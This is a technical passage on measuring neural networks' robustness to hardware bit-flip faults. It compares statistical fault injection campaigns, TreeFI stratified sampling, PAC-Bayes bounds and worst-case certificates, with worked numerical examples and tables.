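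Even if each flip acted independently, a one-point margin would be far too coarse to predict the effect of many flips. If a single random flip changed the answer to a random image with probability one in a million, the probability that at least one of 440,000 independent flips changes the answer would be 36%. If the probability per flip were one in 100 million, it would be 0.4%. A campaign with a one-point margin could not tell these two networks apart, because its estimate of the probability per flip would be close to zero for both.

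The outcome also differs, because a fault usually counts as critical if it changes the network's top prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. If engineers counted changed predictions under random fault patterns instead of single faults, they could still bound R. An input can become wrong only if its prediction changes, so R would be at most the clean error plus the share of changed predictions.

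The number format also affects the share of critical faults. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) studied networks with 32-bit floating-point weights, which store a power of two in a group of bits called the exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.05 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁷. In the clipped 8-bit networks of the running example, a single flip can change a weight by at most about 0.05, so a share measured on one format does not apply to the other.

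Studying single faults is appropriate when faults are rare enough to occur one at a time, as with bit flips caused by radiation. The share of faults that are critical is then the second factor in the formula for dangerous failures per hour. This share is the wrong measure for a memory that runs below its safe voltage, because many faults can be present at once.

The name "statistical fault injection" does not reliably indicate what a study measured. Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, use it for their procedure, but they flip each bit of a small network's 80,680 parameters with the same probability p. They repeat this 100 times, with 10,000 images each time, which gives the same kind of measurement as R̂.

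However, their pseudocode introduces a bias. After each new fault pattern, the program records the new accuracy if it is higher than the last recorded one. If it is lower, the program records it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new accuracy to the last, and otherwise records the last accuracy again. Because every pattern is a fresh draw, harmless patterns are over-represented in the recorded values. If half of all patterns gave an accuracy of 90% and half gave 10%, the true average would be 50%, but the recorded average would approach 82%. The program also flips a bit when the smallest of three random numbers is below p, so a nominal rate of 1% would flip 2.97% of the bits.

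### What the stated margin leaves out

The normal approximation behind the formula is accurate with c = 0.5 and thousands of faults. It is less reliable when engineers replace c with a small measured share to save work. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its method starts with c = 0.5 and a wide margin, measures the share of critical faults, and uses that share to calculate how many more faults to inject. It keeps injecting faults and updating the share until the measured margin reaches the goal.

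In an example with ResNet-20, a network for CIFAR-10, the first round of 670 faults gave a share of 1.32% with a margin of 1.14 points. Another 206 faults lowered the share to 1.28% and the margin to 0.98 points, which met the goal of one point. A single round with c = 0.5 would have taken 16,625 faults. For a margin of 0.1 points, the iterative method needed 69,959 faults on average instead of 1,517,100.

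To check the approximation at such low counts, suppose 11 of 876 faults are critical. The normal approximation gives a range of about 0.3% to 2.2%, while the exact binomial interval is about 0.5% to 2.6%. The exact interval's upper end is 1.3 points above the measured share, so the campaign would have stopped slightly too early.

A round without any critical faults is worse, because its measured margin is zero and the campaign stops. Suppose the goal is a margin of 0.1 percentage points and the first round is planned for a margin of 3 points, which takes about 1,850 faults. If 0.2% of faults are critical, there is a 2.5% chance that this round contains none. The campaign would then end with an estimate of 0%, which is off by twice the permitted margin. That 2.5% chance already exceeds the 1% that 99% confidence allows. Testers can avoid this by calculating exact limits and dividing δ among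 the planned rounds.

If a fault counted as critical whenever it changed at least one prediction, the share of critical faults would rise with the number of test images. A fault that affects one input in 10,000 would count as critical in 63% of tests with 10,000 images and in 1% of tests with 100. Ruospo and colleagues run all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for every injected fault, but their published shares seem to be averages over images instead, since 1.32% of 670 faults is 8.8, which is not a whole number.

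The margin e accounts only for the error from sampling faults. For ResNet-20, Ruospo and colleagues also injected every fault on the list, which took 37 days, and found a share of 1.16%. If this is an average over images, it is exact for the 10,000 images tested but an estimate for other images. By the Chernoff bound, the share over all inputs is below about 1.5% with 99% confidence.

These were stuck-at faults, which fix a bit permanently at 0 or at 1. Each of the network's 268,346 weights has 32 bits and so 64 possible stuck-at faults, about 17.2 million in total. Exactly half fix a bit at the value it already has and change nothing. A share of 1.16% among stuck-at faults therefore corresponds to 2.32% among bit flips. Even two single-fault studies of the same network can thus report shares that differ by a factor of two.

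### Sampling by layer and bit

Engineers often want to know which layers and bits are most vulnerable, so they can protect them. Ruospo and colleagues showed in 2023 that a sample sized for the whole network is too small to identify them. Of the 16,625 faults in a sample from ResNet-20, only 27 fall in the first layer. With c = 0.5, the margin for that layer is about 25 points, compared with one point for the whole network.

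They explain the problem by saying that the binomial distribution requires every fault to have the same probability of being critical, and faults in different layers and bits do not. The overall share can still be estimated, as they also note, because a fault drawn at random from the complete list is critical with the same probability at every draw. Conclusions about a single layer or bit fail because so few of the sampled faults belong to it.

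To fix this, they apply the formula separately to each bit position in each layer. With c = 0.5 throughout, this takes almost 4.9 million faults for ResNet-20. To reduce the number, they estimate c from the weights alone. For each bit position, they calculate how far a flip moves a weight on average and convert this distance into a value of c between 0 and 0.5. Bits with little effect on the weights get a small c and few injections.

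Four campaigns, each designed for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, were compared with the complete list of faults for two networks. The errors in the table are averages over the layers.

| Campaign | ResNet-20: faults | ResNet-20: average error margin | MobileNetV2: faults | MobileNetV2: average error margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample for the network | 16,625 | 1.57 points | 16,639 | 3.28 points |
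| One sample per layer | 307,650 | 0.19 points | 838,988 | 0.01 points |
| Per layer and bit, c = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 0.06 points | 14,894,400 | 0.001 points |
| Per layer and bit, c from the weights | 207,837 | 0.08 points | 778,951 | 0.008 points |

At the speed of the complete ResNet-20 campaign, the last method would take about 11 hours instead of 37 days, but it relies on a guess about which bits matter. Taken literally, its rule sets c = 0 for the bit with the smallest effect, so the sample-size formula gives that bit no injections. This is sensible for the last bit of a 32-bit number, but if the guess is wrong, the method will miss the effect of faults in that bit.

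### TreeFI and the value of a weight

The same bit flip can have very different effects on two floating-point numbers. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the faults into groups, or strata, by the value they corrupt as well as by layer and bit.

The method first collects the values in each layer. For each bit position, it then divides these values into intervals using a regression tree, a program that splits a range where a quantity changes most. Flipping that bit causes a similar numerical change for all values within an interval. The trees needed at most about 15 intervals per layer and bit position. These steps don't require running the damaged network.

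Each interval then gets a risk score s_k between 0 and 1 based on the average size of the change. If a share W_k of the values lies in interval k, the number of injections there is proportional to

W_k · √(s_k(1 − s_k)).

Common intervals with uncertain outcomes receive the most injections. The final estimate is the sum over all intervals of the measured failure rate times W_k, so the unequal sampling does not distort it.

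Suppose, for example, that flipping a certain bit never causes a failure in 90% of values and causes a failure half the time in the other 10%. The overall failure rate is 5%, and the variance of its estimate under ordinary sampling is 0.0475 divided by the number of injections. If all injections go to the second group, the variance falls to 0.1² × 0.25 = 0.0025 divided by that number, so the same precision takes a nineteenth as many injections.

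The saving depends on knowing that the first group is harmless. If 1% of its values caused a failure, the estimate would be 0.9 points too low however many faults the engineers injected into the second group.

TreeFI's estimates were close to the correct values in the one case where Bires and colleagues had a complete reference. For that reference, they injected all 9.4 million single-bit faults into the activations of ResNet8, a small CIFAR-10 network, using 5,000 images. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while the 2023 method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. TreeFI's average error was also lower, especially for the most vulnerable layers and bits. Bires and colleagues attribute the lower error to the weighting by W_k. When they applied the same weighting to the older method's results for one larger network, the two estimates matched.

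No complete reference existed for weight faults, so the study compared the methods with one another. The table gives the number of fault injections and the running time each method needed for a one-point margin of error at 99% confidence. DeiT-Tiny is a transformer, the type of network also used in language models.

| Network | 2023 method | Iterative method | TreeFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, all layers | 753,050 (14 h 34 min) | 1,043,629 (20 h 6 min) | 79,426 (1 h 30 min) |
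| RepVGG-A0, 10 layers | 1,108,540 (34 h 27 min) | 1,560,584 (49 h 3 min) | 62,063 (1 h 55 min) |
| DeiT-Tiny, 6 layers | 310,446 (100 h 55 min) | 694,557 (227 h 27 min) | 48,465 (15 h 46 min) |

The average failure rates from TreeFI and the older methods differed by less than 0.05 points. TreeFI saves fewer injections for weights than for activations because weights vary less in size. The iterative method saved many injections when assessing a whole network, but it needed the most here because it must start with a cautious first round for every layer and bit, including the many bits that hardly matter.

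TreeFI's margin is not a guarantee like the one Hoeffding's inequality gives, because the number of injections depends on the risk scores. Two settings determine these scores, and 60 of the 88 combinations tested stayed within one point of the complete reference for every layer and bit. The recommended combination was one of the 60, but identifying them required a complete reference, which larger networks do not have.

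Bires and colleagues study only single-bit faults in 32-bit numbers and do not consider correlated faults. They use strata to reduce the number of injections, but this would help little with R at p = 1%, because random fault patterns hardly differ from one another. In the running example, each pattern flips the highest bit of about 55,000 weights, with a standard deviation of only 233, so every pattern already contains nearly the same mixture of harmful and harmless flips.

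### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory deals with classifiers whose weights are random, such as a network with random faults. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the theory's two probability distributions over weights, P and Q. P must be fixed before anyone sees the data, while Q may depend on the data in any way. For weight faults, Q would be the distribution of w′ around the trained weights.

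Write R(Q) for the expected error over random inputs and random weights from Q, and R̂_S(Q) for the average error of such weights on the n training examples. With confidence 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(R̂_S(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The left-hand side is the same relative entropy between two error rates as in the Chernoff bound. The new term, the divergence KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as training moves the weights to values that were improbable under P.

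The proof shows where this term comes from. Let r̂(w) be the error of weights w on the sample and r(w) their error over all inputs. For any fixed w, the expectation of exp(n · kl(r̂(w), r(w))) over random data is at most 2√n. Since P does not depend on the data, the expectation of this quantity's average over weights from P is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, that average is at most 2√n/δ with confidence 1 − δ. To move from P to Q, the proof uses the fact that, for any function h of the weights, the average of h under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(h) under P. Jensen's inequality completes the proof.

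Evaluating the bound involves two sampling steps, as in the row argument for the crossed design. R̂_S(Q) is an average over all possible weights, which nobody can calculate, so the tester draws l sets of weights from Q, measures their average error on the training data and uses a Chernoff or Hoeffding bound to limit R̂_S(Q). The PAC-Bayes inequality then extends the result from the training data to all inputs. The probability that either step fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities.

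Langford and Caruana applied this approach to neural networks in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001). They chose how much random noise to add to each weight according to how sensitive the network was to changes in that weight. More noise makes Q overlap more with P, which reduces the divergence, but too much noise raises the error.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data*, adjusted the weights and the noise together to minimize the bound. One of their networks had about 470,000 weights and distinguished the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The bound guaranteed an error of at most 16.1%, and the error on test images was 3.4%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the divergence, which was 5,144 and adds 0.094 to the right-hand side when divided by the 55,000 training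 images.

Their noise was Gaussian, and they chose it to make the bound small. Hardware determines the noise in a chip, so a bound for Gaussian noise does not apply to bit flips. We can calculate the divergence for bit flips directly, however. Let P be the distribution obtained by flipping each stored bit of the untrained network with probability p, and Q the same for the trained network. Every bit that training has changed then contributes

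(1 − 2p) · ln((1 − p)/p)

to the divergence, or 4.5 at p = 1%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If training changed only 1,000 of the 44 million stored bits and the average training error under faults were 2%, the bound would limit R to about 14%. If it changed a quarter of the bits, the divergence would be about 50 million, a thousand times the number of images, and the limit would be practically 100%.

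A higher bit error rate reduces each bit's contribution to the divergence, to 1.8 at p = 10%, because the faults erase more of what the network learned from the data. At p = 50%, the stored bits are completely random, so the divergence is zero, but the network's predictions are no better than guessing.

A held-out test set removes the problem, because Q is fixed once training is over and cannot depend on unused test images. The tester can therefore choose P = Q, which makes the divergence zero. With 10,000 test images, a million fault patterns and 99% confidence, the PAC-Bayes inequality then limits R to about 7.9% for the network trained with bit errors, neglecting the tiny uncertainty from the patterns. The Chernoff bound gives a tighter limit of 7.5% because it covers only this Q, while the PAC-Bayes inequality covers every Q at once.

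In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) used part of the data to choose P and computed the bound on the rest. P can then lie much closer to the trained network, so the divergence is smaller.

PAC-Bayes bounds are most useful when labelled data are so scarce that developers want to train on all of them. The bounds also let developers choose Q after seeing the results on the training data, without a union bound over every network that training could have produced.

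### Worst-case certificates

A certificate proves, without random draws, that no change in a permitted set of weight changes alters the network's prediction for one input. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) developed such certificates in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*. As Stutz and colleagues note, these certificates cover changes measured by the largest change to any weight, so all the weights may move at once, each by up to a radius ρ.

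The simplest way to obtain such a certificate is to carry intervals through the layers. For example, a hypothetical network might have inputs 0.5 and 1 and a single hidden unit with weights 0.8 and 0.4. The unit's value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. The network multiplies this value by 1.0 to score class A and by 0.5 to score class B, so it chooses A, which scores 0.8, over B, which scores 0.4.

If every weight can move by up to ρ = 0.1, the hidden value can change by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.15, so it lies between 0.65 and 0.95. A's score is then at least 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, and B's score is at most 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The prediction is certified because A's lowest possible score exceeds B's highest.

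With ρ = 0.11, the same calculation gives A a score of at least 0.565 and B a score of at most 0.589, so the certificate fails even though the prediction is still safe. The calculation combines a low hidden value for A with a high one for B, but both scores use the same hidden value. A scores higher whenever that value is positive and A's output weight is larger than B's, and both conditions hold for every ρ below 0.25.

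Linear bounds reduce this loss. They limit each score above and below by linear functions of earlier values, rather than by a separate interval, so common terms can cancel when the scores are compared. The bounds are still approximate in deep networks, where every layer adds some slack, so a failed certificate does not prove that a harmful fault exists.

Bit flips need a different set of permitted changes, because a single flip can change one weight by a large amount and leave the others unchanged. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) introduces BFAVerifier, a program that either proves that the permitted bit flips cannot cause harm or identifies all vulnerable parameters. It represents a possibly corrupted parameter by a symbol and calculates which outputs the network could produce. The method is sound, meaning it never certifies a network that such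 an attack could harm. Experiments covered several network architectures, numbers of bits per weight and limits on the attacker.

Symbols are necessary because the number of cases grows quickly with the number of flips. The network in the running example has 44 million possible single flips and almost 10¹⁵ possible pairs, and without symbols each would need a separate check for every input.

Certificates for a few flips can contribute to a bound on R when faults are rare. If an input has a certificate that its correct answer survives any k flips, only patterns with more than k flips can make the network misclassify it. Therefore

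R ≤ share of inputs without such a certificate + P(more than k flips).

The tester can estimate the first term on a test set, with the usual margin. At a bit error rate of one in a billion, the network would have 0.044 flips on average, and the probability of two or more would be about 0.09%, so certificates for single flips would be nearly sufficient.

At p = 1%, these certificates contribute practically nothing. The number of flips averages about 440,000, with a standard deviation of 660, so a certificate for up to 1,000 flips would cover almost none of the patterns. A certificate for a small radius ρ does not help either. Even if the radius allowed any change to the lower four bits of every weight, a pattern would stay within it only if none of the 22 million upper bits flipped, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶⁰⁰⁰.

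Flipping 640 chosen bits is enough to make even the network trained with random bit errors misclassify most images. No sound verification method, however fast, could therefore certify most of that network's predictions against 440,000 arbitrary flips, because the statements it would have to prove are false.

### The methods side by side

The first row of the table is the approach based on concentration inequalities.

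| Method | What it bounds | What is random | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with random fault patterns | Expected robust error R | Test inputs and fault patterns | Both are independent draws from the distributions in use | 10,000 labelled images with a fresh pattern each, for a range-only margin of 1.52 points |
| Statistical fault injection | Usually the share of single faults that change an output, on the tested images | Which faults the engineers inject | Random choice from a complete fault list; normal approximation | 16,625 faults, each on 10,000 images, for a one-point margin on ResNet-20 |
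| PAC-Bayes bound | Expected error under random weights; equal to R if Q is the fault distribution | Training examples and sampled weights | P is fixed before seeing the data | No held-out images, but many runs on the training set and a limit that rises with the divergence |
| Worst-case certificate | Whether any permitted fault can change a given prediction | Nothing | The real fault is among the permitted ones | A separate proof for each input, which becomes harder as the network and the permitted faults grow |
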